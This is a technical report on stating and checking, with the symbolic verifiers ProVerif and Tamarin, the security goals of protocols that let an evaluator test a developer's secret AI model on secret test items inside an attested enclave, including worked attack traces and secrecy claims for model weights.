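# Formal security goals for evaluating a secret AI model on a secret test

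## What a confidential evaluation is and how a symbolic verifier reads a claim about it

A confidential evaluation tests an AI model while keeping the model secret from the test's owner and the test secret from the model's owner. The developer, D, owns the model's weights, M, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The evaluator, E, owns the test items, T, which are prompts or tasks, usually with answers or a scoring rule. Both encrypt their secrets and send them to a protected computer called an enclave, which runs the test and should release only a result, R.

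Confidential evaluation is useful because either side takes a risk by handing over its secret. If D gives M to E, then E, or anyone who breaks into E's computers, can keep a copy of the model. If E gives T to D, which in practice means sending the prompts to D's servers, D can train on them, on purpose or by accident. The next model's score on T then no longer measures much, a problem called benchmark contamination. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the same tradeoff and announces an August 2026 pilot in which Google and outside partners run a confidential evaluation of a proprietary Gemini model. Until now, developers and testers have relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts. An enclave replaces part of the promise with something E can check.

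Ordinary encryption doesn't resolve the conflict, because a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, and both must be decrypted first. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them, would avoid this in principle, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it not yet mature enough for models at this scale. The largest have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. M and T therefore have to be decrypted on the same machine, which raises the question of what D and E can know about that machine from a distance.

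### The enclave and its evidence

Normally, whoever controls a computer's operating system can read the memory of every program running on it. An enclave is a part of the machine (one process, one container or a whole virtual machine) that the hardware isolates from the rest. Even the operating system's kernel cannot read its memory, and debugging features such as breakpoints do not work inside it. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data on the way into memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it. The host, meaning whoever operates the machine, therefore sees only ciphertext in memory. The host may be a cloud company, D or E.

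Large models run on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate chips, so the closed region has to include them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the region. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, support isolation and encryption themselves. Others are attached to the enclave on the main processor as an extension of it.

Isolation alone does not help someone who connects over a network. E sees only an address, and anything could be answering from it. E needs three cryptographic tools to tell a real enclave from an impostor.

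A *hash* function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can in practice find two different files that give the same one. A *signature* is a value that someone computes from a message with a private key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The checker learns whose public key it is from a certificate, which *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (Syverson and Cervesato, 2001) describes as a message from a well-known trusted party that binds a key to its owner. A *nonce* is an unpredictable random value that a party generates and sends out, so any later message containing it must have been created after the nonce was sent.

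With these, an enclave can prove what software it runs. The procedure goes by the name of remote attestation, and in outline it runs like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a private signing key, the attestation key, into the hardware, where ordinary software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the public half.
2. When software loads into the enclave, the hardware hashes it. This hash is the *measurement*. It can cover the operating system underneath and the boot process as well as the program itself.
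3. E sends the enclave a nonce.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, E's nonce and any other data the enclave wants to include, typically a public key it has just generated. The signed statement is the *evidence*.
5. E checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the measurement with the hash of the software that D and E agreed on, and looks for its own nonce. If everything matches, E encrypts T with the public key in the evidence and sends it.

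D goes through the same steps before sending M. The term "evidence" comes from *RFC 9334*, a description of attestation by the internet standards body IETF, where it means the believable information a machine produces about itself. The nonce is there because anyone can store evidence and reuse it later. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes an attacker who records evidence from a healthy machine, corrupts the machine, and then sends the old recording.

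E still has to trust two things. The first is the hardware vendor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require of the service provider that the root private key has not leaked and that the hardware measures and signs correctly. If the attestation key leaks, an attacker can sign evidence for an enclave that doesn't exist. Such a leak is plausible. In *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) build their own attestation scheme on enclaves. They note that secret keys held inside enclaves are subject to side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from traces of the computation such as its timing, and that losing such a key would directly break one of their scheme's main guarantees.

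The other is the measured code. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is safe. A program that runs the test faithfully and then leaks the weights still has a valid measurement. Someone therefore has to read the code before the comparison in step 5 is meaningful. This is why the strictest security levels in RAND's work on protecting weights, as summarized by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, require enclave code to be fixed in advance, audited and signed. In an evaluation, the code to read includes the harness H, the software and settings that give the model the test items and score its answers. The result is then a function of three inputs, R = eval(M, H, T), and its usefulness depends on all three.

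### Messages as terms

Even if the vendor is honest and the code is good, the protocol may be flawed. The protocol specifies who sends what, in what order, and what each party checks before going on. Even protocols of three or four messages can have flaws that careful people overlook. A program called a symbolic verifier searches all possible runs of a protocol for an attack. To make that search feasible, it ignores the bits and treats each message as a formal expression, called a *term*.

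The basic terms are names. Some names are public, such as the identities of the parties. Others, the keys and nonces, are fresh, which means that no one knows them until someone generates them. Function symbols represent the cryptographic operations, and equations state how those operations interact. Most of what follows needs only a few of these symbols and equations.

| Term | Meaning | Equations |
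|---|---|---|
| `<x, y>` | two messages joined | `fst(<x, y>) = x` and `snd(<x, y>) = y` |
| `h(x)` | hash of x | none |
| `pk(k)` | public key belonging to private key k | none |
| `aenc(x, pk(k))` | x encrypted with that public key | `adec(aenc(x, pk(k)), k) = x` |
| `sign(x, k)` | x signed with private key k | `checksign(sign(x, k), pk(k)) = x` and `getmess(sign(x, k)) = x` |

In this notation, evidence is `sign(<m, d>, ak)`, where m is the measurement, d the data the enclave chose and ak the attestation key. The last equation in the table lets anyone read a signed message without a key, following the standard treatment in the *ProVerif 2.05* manual (Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues, 2023). The signature protects the evidence against forgery but does not hide its contents, so whatever an enclave puts into its evidence becomes public.

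The model has no equation for recovering x from `h(x)` or k from `pk(k)`, so nobody in the model can invert a hash or compute a private key from its public key. This is what people mean when they say that a symbolic verifier assumes perfect cryptography.

The attacker takes its name from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who introduced it in 1983. Every message between honest parties passes through the hands of a Dolev-Yao attacker, who can read it, change it, redirect it or drop it. What this attacker cannot do is break the cryptography by cleverness. Morio, Ivanov and Künnemann (2026), in *A Sound Translation from Tamarin to ProVerif*, write the attacker out as five rules. With K(x) for "the attacker knows x", they come to this:

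- When a party sends x on the network, K(x) follows.
- The attacker can generate a fresh name n, and then K(n).
- K(a) holds for every public name a.
- From K(x₁), …, K(xₙ) follows K(f(x₁, …, xₙ)), for every function symbol f with n arguments.
- If K(x), the attacker can deliver x to any party as an incoming message.

The attacker can compute only what the fourth rule and the equations allow. For example, an attacker who holds `aenc(T, pk(k))` and their own private key `a` can apply `adec` to them. The result, `adec(aenc(T, pk(k)), a)`, matches no equation because `a` is not `k`, so the expression is useless to the attacker.

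The classic attacker controls only communications, but an enclave's host also controls the operating system, as Liskij and colleagues point out about their own setting. Modelling an enclave therefore requires a somewhat stronger attacker. One can treat everything that passes between the enclave and its host as network traffic open to the attacker, while keeping what happens inside the enclave out of reach. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) models a machine-learning enclave along these lines, as a set of rules that uses an attestation key to sign a message containing the identity of the enclave's code, a fresh nonce and other data. The enclave's adherence to these rules is an assumption of the model, the formal counterpart of trusting the measured code, and the verifier's search does not test it.

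The attacker can also be a participant. Blanchet and colleagues remark that the attacker's environment already covers dishonest participants, so a modeller writes out only the honest ones. This convention is useful for a confidential evaluation, where E counts as part of the attacker, with all of E's keys, if the claim is about D's weights, and D does if the claim is about E's test items.

### A two-message exchange and the attack on it

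Here is about the simplest protocol by which E could get test items into an enclave. The enclave generates a private key k and sends the public half, `pk(k)`. E answers with `aenc(T, pk(k))`. In the input language of ProVerif, one of the two verifiers discussed below, and leaving out the declarations of types and functions, it looks like this:

```
free c: channel.
free T: bitstring [private].
query attacker(T).

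let enclave   = new k: skey; out(c, pk(k)); in(c, x: bitstring).
let evaluator = in(c, y: pkey); out(c, aenc(T, y)).

process (!enclave) | (!evaluator)
```

The channel c is the public network. The word `private` means the attacker does not know T at the start, `new` generates a fresh name, and the exclamation marks allow any number of copies of each party to run in parallel. The `query` line contains the claim to check, which is that the attacker never obtains T.

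The claim is false, and the verifier would return a trace like the following, with comments added on the right:

```
in(c, pk(a))                            E receives a key that the attacker made
out(c, ~M) with ~M = aenc(T, pk(a))     E encrypts the test items with it
adec(~M, a) = T                         the attacker decrypts them
```

The attacker generates a private key a, computes `pk(a)` and delivers it to E in place of the enclave's key. E cannot detect the substitution. The enclave does not appear in the trace, so the quality of its memory encryption makes no difference to this attack.

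The claim holds once the enclave sends the evidence `sign(<m, pk(k)>, ak)` instead of the bare key, and E encrypts only after checking the signature and finding the expected measurement m inside. An attacker can still rent a genuine enclave, load it with their own software and obtain genuine evidence `sign(<m', pk(a)>, ak)`, and a realistic model has to include this ability. But m' is the hash of different software, so E rejects the evidence.

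Most attacks are harder to see. The running example in the manual by Blanchet and colleagues is a three-message handshake in which a server signs its own identity and a new session key, then encrypts the signed pair for a client. The client checks the signature and uses the key to send a secret. ProVerif finds that a dishonest participant can open a session with the server, decrypt the signed pair, encrypt it again for an honest client and pass it on. The client accepts the server's genuine signature and sends its secret encrypted under a key the attacker knows. Adding the client's identity to the signed message prevents this attack, because a client can then reject a signature made for another client.

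Published standards contain mistakes of this kind too. In *Misbinding Raw Public Keys to Identities in TLS*, Moustafa, Sethi and Aura (2024) modelled a little-studied mode of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, in which the parties present public keys without certificates. Their ProVerif analysis found attacks in which one party is mistaken about the other's identity.

### Three forms of claim

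A verifier can check a goal such as "keep my test items secret" only if it is stated more exactly. Nearly everything D or E could want from the protocol has to be expressed in one of three forms.

**The attacker never derives x.** This is the form of the query above. In the notation of Tamarin, the other verifier, it reads:

```
All x #i. Secret(x) @i ==> not (Ex #j. K(x) @j)
```

This claim means that if a party marks a value x as secret at any point i of a run, the attacker does not know x at any point j of that run. `Secret(x)` is an *event*, a label that the modeller attaches to a step of the protocol. Events do not affect the run or reveal anything to the attacker. A *trace* is the sequence of events in one run, and the claim is true if it holds on every trace.

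Whether a secrecy claim is true can depend on which party makes it. The *Property Specification* chapter of the Tamarin Prover manual describes a protocol with a single message, in which A encrypts a fresh value with B's public key and sends it to B. Both mark the value as secret. A's claim is true, but B's is false because anyone can encrypt a value with B's public key, so the value B receives may have come from the attacker. The enclave in the two-message exchange is in B's position. Once the evidence is in place, E can be sure that T is secret, but the enclave cannot be sure that what it decrypts is T.

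Claims often need an exception as well. In Tamarin Prover's *Initial Example*, a client sends a server an encrypted key and gets the key's hash back. The claim is that the attacker never learns the key *unless* the attacker has obtained the server's long-term private key. In a model that allows such thefts, the claim fails without this exception, but for a reason that was already known. For an enclave, the natural exception is theft of the attestation key, and stating it makes the trust in the vendor explicit.

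**If event A happened, then event B happened before.** This form, known as a correspondence, covers authentication and agreement. Suppose E's process records `SendsTests(y)` when it encrypts T with the key y, and the agreed enclave program records `MadeKey(y)` when it generates y. The claim is then:

```
query y: pkey; event(SendsTests(y)) ==> event(MadeKey(y)).
```

The claim is that for every public key y, if E sent the test items encrypted under y, then the right software in a real enclave had already made y. This is true with evidence. Without evidence, the trace already given is a counterexample, because E uses `pk(a)`, which no enclave made.

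Without the shared variable y, the claim would be only that some enclave made some key before E sent anything, which is nearly worthless. Blanchet and colleagues give the general rule that adding arguments to the events strengthens the claim. They also warn that an event to the right of the arrow has to come before at least one of its party's outgoing messages. Otherwise the party can send all its messages without ever reaching the event, and the claim fails whatever the protocol. So `MadeKey` belongs before the enclave sends its evidence.

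Even in the repaired exchange, the attacker can record the evidence and deliver it to E repeatedly. E then records `SendsTests(pk(k))` each time, although the enclave recorded `MadeKey(pk(k))` only once. The correspondence above is still true, because an earlier `MadeKey` exists. If E wants to exclude such replays, the claim must be *injective*, which means that each occurrence of A has its own occurrence of B. The manual gives the example of a customer who starts one transaction and should not pay for several. Here, including a nonce from E in the evidence, as in step 3 of the attestation procedure, would make the injective claim true, provided that each run of the enclave makes a new key and answers only one nonce.

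A correspondence such as "A only after B" also holds trivially on every trace if a mistake in the model means that A can never happen. The same manual demonstrates this with a script in which the first event is unreachable, and describes such unreachable points as a common source of errors for new users. Tamarin users guard against this by also checking that the protocol runs to its end on at least one trace.

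**The attacker cannot tell version 1 from version 2.** Both forms so far are *trace claims*, which a verifier can check on each run separately. Trace claims are too coarse for some kinds of secrecy. Suppose E uses one of two test sets, T1 or T2, and the attacker knows both but wants to find out which one E used. The claim "The attacker never derives T1" is false from the start and has nothing to do with what E wants to protect. E wants a run with T1 to look the same from outside as a run with T2. This is an *equivalence claim*, which compares two whole versions of the protocol.

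The two-message exchange fails it even with the evidence added. The attacker reads `pk(k)` from the evidence, computes `aenc(T1, pk(k))` and compares the result with the message E sent. If they are equal, the test set was T1. The Tamarin manual has a similar toy example, in which the protocol generates fresh values a and b, publishes a, and then sends the encryption of one of them. The verifier proves that b stays secret on every trace, yet anyone can find out which value was encrypted by encrypting a and comparing. These attacks work because the model represents encryption as a function that always gives the same output for the same input. If encryption also takes a fresh random number r, as in `aenc(T1, r, pk(k))`, the attacker can no longer reproduce the ciphertext and the two versions look alike. Good real encryption is randomized in this way, so in this case only the model had to change.

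Voting is the standard example of a property that needs this form of claim. If two voters swap their votes, an observer who sees the final count must not be able to tell. The count and the vote values ("a" and "b") are public. Only the link between each voter and their vote is secret, and no claim of the form "the attacker never derives x" can express that.

### ProVerif and Tamarin

The two most widely used verifiers, ProVerif and Tamarin, both take as input the cryptographic functions with their equations, the protocol, and the claims. In ProVerif, a protocol is a set of small programs that send and receive messages, as in the listing above. ProVerif translates these programs into Horn clauses, which are if-then rules about what the attacker can come to know, and reasons on those (Blanchet, 2015, *Automatic Verification of Security Protocols in the Symbolic Model*). In Tamarin, a protocol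 is a set of rewriting rules over a pool of facts. A rule applies when the facts on its left side are in the pool, and it replaces them with the facts on its right side, except that facts marked as permanent stay in the pool. To prove a claim, Tamarin assumes that some run violates it and works backwards through every way that run could have come about. If they all lead to contradictions, the claim is proved, and if one turns out to be possible, it is a counterexample.

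Either tool can return a proof, return an attack, or give no answer. A proof covers any number of parties running any number of sessions at once. An attack is returned as a trace that someone can follow step by step. The third outcome is unavoidable because the problem is undecidable when the number of sessions is unlimited, meaning that no program can settle every case. *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols* (2017), a tutorial, adds that secrecy becomes decidable if the number of sessions is fixed in advance.

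Tamarin and ProVerif may both fail to terminate. When Tamarin does, users should guide the proof by hand, according to Tamarin Prover's manual. ProVerif can also finish without an answer, because its translation into clauses loses some information, such as the fact that a certain step can happen only once. It may therefore find a derivation of the secret that no real run could follow. ProVerif tries to turn each such derivation into an actual trace, reports an attack only if it succeeds, and otherwise prints "cannot be proved". According to OCaml's *proverif* page, the tool can give false attacks, but any property it proves does hold.

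In return, ProVerif is usually faster. Morio and colleagues translated 121 Tamarin models into ProVerif's language and compared the tools claim by claim. ProVerif was faster on 316 of the 344 claims on which both tools finished with a result, and the median ratio of Tamarin's running time to ProVerif's was 6.7 to 1. Excluding protocols that use the XOR operation, which the translation only approximates, both tools gave a definite verdict on 238 claims and agreed on 237. The translation had already flagged the remaining claim as resting on an incomplete model.

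Both tools have been used on real protocols. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*, list TLS 1.3 and the Signal messaging protocol for ProVerif. For Tamarin they list Apple's iMessage protocol PQ3 and a flaw in an early draft of TLS 1.3. They surveyed 16 experienced users, a small sample from a small community. When a proof fails and no attack appears, these users simplify the model, add intermediate claims for the tool to prove first, or recheck their abstractions. They also reported difficulty making sure that the model matches the real protocol, which a proof or an attack from the tool doesn't remove. In the two-message example, a modeller who forgot that attackers can run their own enclaves would get a proof even if E never looked at the measurement.

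## An example protocol and the promises each party needs

The protocol below adds a developer and a result to the two-message exchange. It is an example made for this report, and nobody has run it through ProVerif or Tamarin, so any claim about its security rests on reasoning by hand.

D has a private signature key kD, E has kE, and everyone knows the matching public keys. D also picks a random number rM and computes a *commitment* to the model, `cM = h(<M, rM>)`. D can publish cM safely because nobody can invert the hash. D cannot later claim that cM commits to a different model, because nobody can find a second input with the same hash. To *open* the commitment, D reveals M and rM, and the recipient repeats the hash. E commits to the test items in the same way, with `cT = h(<T, rT>)`. Without the random number, anyone who suspected that E was using test set T1 could hash T1 and compare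 the result with E's commitment.

The protocol has five steps:

1. D and E agree on the harness H, which both can read, and on its measurement m. The settings in H include the public keys of D and E, so m also fixes whose signatures the enclave accepts. D publishes cM with the signature `sign(<model, cM>, kD)`, and E publishes cT with `sign(<tests, cT>, kE)`.
2. D sends the enclave a nonce nD, and E sends a nonce nE.
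3. The enclave reads in the two signed commitments, makes a fresh key pair k and `pk(k)`, and returns the start evidence to both parties: `sign(<start, m, pk(k), cM, cT, nD, nE>, ak)`.
4. D and E each check the signature, the measurement, both commitments and their own nonce. D then sends `aenc(sign(<model, M, rM, pk(k)>, kD), pk(k))`, and E sends `aenc(sign(<tests, T, rT, pk(k)>, kE), pk(k))`.
5. The enclave decrypts both messages, checks the signatures and the openings, and computes R = eval(M, H, T). It sends the result evidence to both parties, `sign(<result, m, cM, cT, nD, nE, R>, ak)`, and shuts down.

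The words `start`, `result`, `model` and `tests` are public labels that prevent anyone from using one kind of message in place of another. In step 4 the signature has to be inside the encryption, since anyone can read a signed message. The signed part includes `pk(k)` so that nobody can reuse the signed message in another run. Anyone can also read the evidence in step 5, so R becomes public as soon as the enclave sends it. If D and E want to keep R private, the enclave has to encrypt it for them.

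Published designs look similar. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that generates a fresh key, attests to it, receives the encrypted model from one party and the encrypted test from the other, and then attests to hashes of both. The weights are too large for public-key encryption, so the enclave uses its key pair only to set up a faster symmetric key with each party. The paper omits nonces because it leaves replay prevention to real implementations. In *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the August 2026 pilot, the enclave's evidence contains both a fresh public key and a nonce from the party checking it.

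The example assumes that D and E can both read all the code. Trask and colleagues point out that the code for running a model and the evaluator's analysis code can both contain trade secrets. They propose letting each party hide parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### Events

Claims about the example can refer to five events. Let s stand for the six values after the label in the start evidence:

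```
s = <m, pk(k), cM, cT, nD, nE>

DevSends(s)         D has checked the start evidence and is about to send M
EvalSends(s)        E has checked the start evidence and is about to send T
EnclaveRuns(s, R)   the enclave has computed R and is about to send the result evidence
DevAccepts(s, R)    D has checked the result evidence
EvalAccepts(s, R)   E has checked the result evidence
```

Only an enclave running the agreed H records `EnclaveRuns`, and an attacker's enclave running other software records nothing. The result evidence doesn't contain `pk(k)`, so D and E take that part of s from the start evidence, which they match to the result using the nonces.

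The InformIT textbook chapter *Expressing Security Protocol Goals* uses Commit for the event at the end of a party's run and Running for the partner's matching earlier event. In the example protocol, the two `Accepts` events are the Commit events.

### What D needs and what E needs

The protocol needs separately stated goals, because its five steps don't determine what it is for. *Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS* (2019) names "knowing what to prove" as a difficulty in protocol verification. The TLS specification promised secrecy for "any authenticated connection" without defining the term, so the paper defines it as a connection in which both parties use their private keys. The goal "neither side sees the other's secret" is about as vague, and it doesn't cover the result.

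In plain words, D needs the following:

- Nobody learns more about M than D agreed to release through R.
- M goes only to an enclave running H, and the enclave runs it only on the test items behind cT. E can't swap in a harder test, or one designed to extract information about the weights, after committing.
- Nobody can attribute a score to M that H did not compute.

E needs these:

- D learns no more about T than E agreed to release. This includes the model's responses, since a response often gives away the question. In the 2026 pilot the developer could see neither prompts nor responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.
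- The model that took the test is the one behind cM.
- H ran on the whole of T, and nobody altered the score afterwards.
- R comes from this run, and D can't repeat the test in secret and show only the best score.

The last of these is a realistic worry. Trask and colleagues cite a study of the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which found that one leading lab had tested 27 private variants of a model and published the best one's score.

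The lists differ partly because each party already knows its own input. D needs proof that T is the right test but not that M is the right model, and E needs the reverse. The secrets also differ in how easy they are to guess. An attacker can't guess a file of several hundred gigabytes but may well guess that a test contains a certain well-known question, so a secrecy claim that is good enough for M may be too weak for T.

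D and E also lose different things if the protocol fails. E can write new test items with some effort, but D can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. This may be why most work on outside access has started from the developer's worries. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that this neglects the evaluators, whose independence and results are hard to trust if they don't have privacy too.

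### Who may be corrupt

Whether a protocol meets its goals depends on the attacker, so the InformIT chapter counts the attacker as part of the specification. A protocol for satellite links, for example, might assume that outsiders can overhear and forge messages but can't block them.

Many protocol claims are about two honest partners and an outsider. The TLS analysis, for instance, concludes that a pair of honest agents can securely establish a shared secret. In a confidential evaluation, the other party counts as part of the attacker. Assuming that both are corrupt doesn't work for secrecy, though. A corrupt D can simply publish M, and then the claim that M stays secret is false whatever the protocol does. So each claim has to name who is honest:

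| The claim protects | Honest | Controlled by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| D | D and the enclave running H | E, the host, the network |
| E | E and the enclave running H | D, the host, the network |
| An outside reader of R | The enclave running H | D, E, the host, the network |

To model a corrupt E, one publishes kE on the network and lets the attacker act as E. The attacker can then commit to any test items, sign them correctly and take part in as many runs as D agrees to. The last row is for a reader, such as a regulator, who may trust neither D nor E. This reader can still conclude that H produced R from whatever model and test cM and cT commit to. But if D and E collude, they can choose a test that the model is sure to pass, and the evidence will still be valid.

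Cloud companies describe the host as another party. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* has separate roles for the code's author, the machine's operator and the data's owners, none of whom has to trust the others. One organisation may have several of these roles. In the 2026 pilot, Google's model ran on Google's cloud, so Google was both host and developer.

In the symbolic model, any claim that is true in E's row of the table remains true when D and the host are the same company, because that row already puts both under the attacker's control. Their being the same company does matter for things the model leaves out.

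Physical access is one concern. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers models running in enclaves on customers' machines, lists side channels and physical attacks among the threats the technology does not protect against. Schnabl and colleagues are more optimistic, and rely on isolation and memory encryption to keep out attackers who can take snapshots of memory or use side channels. If NVIDIA is right, E has more to fear when the host is also the developer, because the company with physical access to the machines would then benefit from reading T.

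The host can also switch the machine off. Trask and colleagues write that this is the only special privilege of the party that launches the enclave, and NVIDIA likewise trusts the operator for availability but not for secrecy. When D is the host, D can read R as it leaves the enclave and, if the score is bad, discard E's copy and report a crash. The claims in the table don't rule this out, because they are all claims that something bad never happens, and a result that never arrives doesn't violate any of them. E does notice the missing result, because E has recorded `EvalSends(s)` but never reaches `EvalAccepts(s, R)`. D also can't repeat the test alone, because a new enclave has a new key and E has to send T again. So E's best protection is probably to count unfinished runs and publish the number along with the score.

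### "Holds unless" clauses

Even an honest party's keys can be stolen, so claims need exceptions. Tamarin's client-server example, for instance, has one for when the server's key is stolen. A claim's "holds unless" clause lists every compromise under which the claim no longer has to hold.

For example, suppose the model includes a rule by which the attacker steals an attestation key x, and that this rule records `Leak('ak', x)`. One of E's claims could then be:

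```
All s R #i. EvalAccepts(s, R) @i
  ==> (Ex #j. EnclaveRuns(s, R) @j & #j < #i)
    | (Ex x #r. Leak('ak', x) @r & #r < #i)
```

That is, whenever E accepts a result, either an enclave running H produced it earlier, or someone had already stolen an attestation key. The condition `#r < #i` makes the claim stronger by counting only thefts that happen before E accepts.

*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) gives such a list for almost every goal of a family of protocols that combine attestation with TLS. The integrity of the evidence holds unless the attestation key leaks or the hash function is weak. Agreement between client and server on all parameters covers more, so it can also fail if a temporary key leaks or if the key exchange or encryption is weak. The attacker in Sardar's model can also steal the server's long-term key, but none of the lists includes that theft,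 so the goals have to hold even when it happens.

Different claims about the example need different exceptions. If the temporary key k leaks, even long after the run, an attacker who recorded the messages in step 4 can decrypt M and T. The attacker still can't forge a result, because that requires ak. An attacker who steals ak before step 4 can forge start evidence containing their own key and so obtain M and T. Stealing ak after step 4 doesn't help to decrypt anything, because k doesn't depend on ak. The secrecy claims therefore need exceptions for a leak of k at any time and a leak of ak before the secret is sent.

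It also matters how many runs a stolen key affects, and *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats this as part of comparing designs. The key k belongs to a single run, so its exception should name that k. The exception for attestation keys has to be much broader. In step 4, E accepts any key that the manufacturer has certified, so a key stolen from any of the manufacturer's chips is enough to deceive E. The claim above therefore uses `Ex x` instead of naming one machine's key.

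An exception can also make a claim true but worthless. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report, which increased the trust placed in Google. If the attacker in E's claim is all of Google, then the attacker has the signing key from the start, so the exception always applies. For the claim to be useful, E has to assume that Google's attestation service is honest even if Google's model team is not. That assumption may be reasonable, but the claim should state it.

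Some conditions never appear as exceptions because they are assumptions of the model. Sardar assumes, among other things, that whoever checks the evidence already has the right expected measurements and the right public keys. In the example, this means assuming D and E have computed m correctly, and the verifier gives no warning if they haven't.

### A model that can finish

E's claim above is also true if a mistake in the model prevents E from ever accepting anything, but a proof that relies on this is *vacuous*.

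Suppose the modeller writes D's commitment as `h(<M, rM>)` but has the enclave compare it with `h(<rM, M>)`. These are different terms, so the check in step 5 always fails. The enclave never computes R, and nobody records `EnclaveRuns`, `DevAccepts` or `EvalAccepts`, so the verifier reports every agreement claim about the result as proved. A proof of secrecy would also be misleading, because the modelled protocol never releases a result, and much of the leakage could occur through the result.

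The remedy is to ask the verifier for at least one complete run. In Tamarin this is a separate claim, marked `exists-trace`:

```
lemma can_finish: exists-trace
  "Ex s R #a #b #c #d #e.
     DevSends(s) @a & EvalSends(s) @b & EnclaveRuns(s, R) @c
   & DevAccepts(s, R) @d & EvalAccepts(s, R) @e
   & #a < #c & #b < #c & #c < #d & #c < #e
   & not (Ex t x #r. Leak(t, x) @r)"
```

The last line excludes stolen keys of any type t. Without it, Tamarin might find a run in which the attacker forged some of the messages, even if the honest protocol cannot finish.

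Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) included such a check in *PRA-TLS*, where they used Tamarin to analyze a protocol for attesting the ordinary program that calls an enclave. Tamarin found a run with all the steps in the intended order. This shows that their other claims, on replay, forgery and relayed evidence, did not hold only because the model could not run. As they note, it doesn't establish that the protocol is secure.

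Finding one complete run with everyone honest is still a weak test. D's claims are about runs in which the attacker plays E, so the modeller should also check that D can reach `DevAccepts` in such a run. One ought to exist, because the attacker has kE and can follow the protocol correctly. If Tamarin finds none, the model probably restricts a corrupt E too much, and a proof of D's claims would show little about a dishonest evaluator.

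## Secrecy of the weights and of the test items

D's secrecy claim, the simpler one, is that if D is honest and sends M only after checking the start evidence, the attacker never derives M, even if the attacker plays E and runs the host. This is *derivability secrecy*, which fails only if the attacker can compute the whole term M.

The event `DevSends(s)` contains a commitment to M but not M itself, so the claim needs another event. In step 4, after all the checks, D records `SendsWeights(M, y)` just before encrypting M with y, the public key in the evidence. In Tamarin the claim is:

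```
lemma weights_secret:
  "All M y #i. SendsWeights(M, y) @i ==>
      not (Ex #j. K(M) @j)
    | (Ex k #u #r. SendsWeights(M, pk(k)) @u & Leak('k', k) @r)
    | (Ex z x #u #r. SendsWeights(M, z) @u & Leak('ak', x) @r & #r < #u)"
```

The last two lines are the exceptions for stolen temporary and attestation keys. Both cover every run in which D sent M, because D will probably have the same model tested more than once. If they covered only the run at `#i`, and someone stole the temporary key of a run in March and decrypted M, the claim about January's run would fail although nothing went wrong in January.

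D's signature key kD needs no exception because it doesn't decrypt anything. A thief could still use it to publish commitments and submit models in D's name, which is bad for the result.

### What each condition prevents

The secrecy claim can hold only if M is secret at the start. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in which the public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models. In a formal model of that pilot, M would be a public name, so the secrecy claim would fail before anyone sent a message. GPT-2 was adequate for the pilot's purpose, which was to try out how two organisations approve a joint computation.

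D also has to be honest in every run, because a developer who skips the checks once for a trusted partner can permanently lose the secrecy of M.

Now suppose D doesn't check the signature on the evidence. The attacker can then write the whole statement, with their own public key in it, and sign it with any key b:

```
in(c, sign(<start, m, pk(a), cM, cT, nD, nE>, b))
out(c, ~X) with ~X = aenc(sign(<model, M, rM, pk(a)>, kD), pk(a))
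getmess(adec(~X, a)) = <model, M, rM, pk(a)>
```

If D checks the signature but not the measurement, the attacker can obtain M by using a rented enclave running their own software, as in the two-message exchange. D can check both and still send the weights to the wrong machine by taking the encryption key from somewhere other than the signed statement.

D has to check the evidence before sending anything useful, but if the weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, uploading them after the check would be slow. D could instead upload the weights early, encrypted with a symmetric key w that only D has, and send w after checking the evidence. `SendsWeights` then belongs just before D sends w.

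The nonce nD also limits the time an attacker has to steal k, although the claim is true even without it. Without a nonce, the host could start an enclave, store its evidence, spend months extracting k through a side channel, and then show the evidence to D. D would encrypt M with the public key matching k, and the attacker could decrypt it. The claim would still be true because it has an exception for every theft of k. With the nonce, D knows that k is newer than nD, so the attacker has perhaps minutes instead of months. For the claim to reflect this benefit, the modeller has to narrow the exception to thefts that happen after D chose nD.

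This claim doesn't depend on D's checks of the two commitments. If the evidence contains a commitment to some other model, the enclave stops because M doesn't match it. If it contains a commitment to some other test, M runs on the wrong items, but the attacker still can't derive M. The function `eval` has no equation that recovers M, so the claim doesn't cover anything that leaks through the result.

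The claim also covers only the exact term M, not altered copies of the model. Schnabl and colleagues include an optional step in which an enclave makes a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. In a symbolic model this copy would be a term `quant(M)` with no equation leading back to M, so the attacker could have the copy while the claim about M remained true. A stolen copy would still be useful. In the team's tests, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 running in an enclave scored about 51 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, compared with about 59 percent for the 16-bit version on a GPU. D therefore needs a separate secrecy claim for each usable version of the model.

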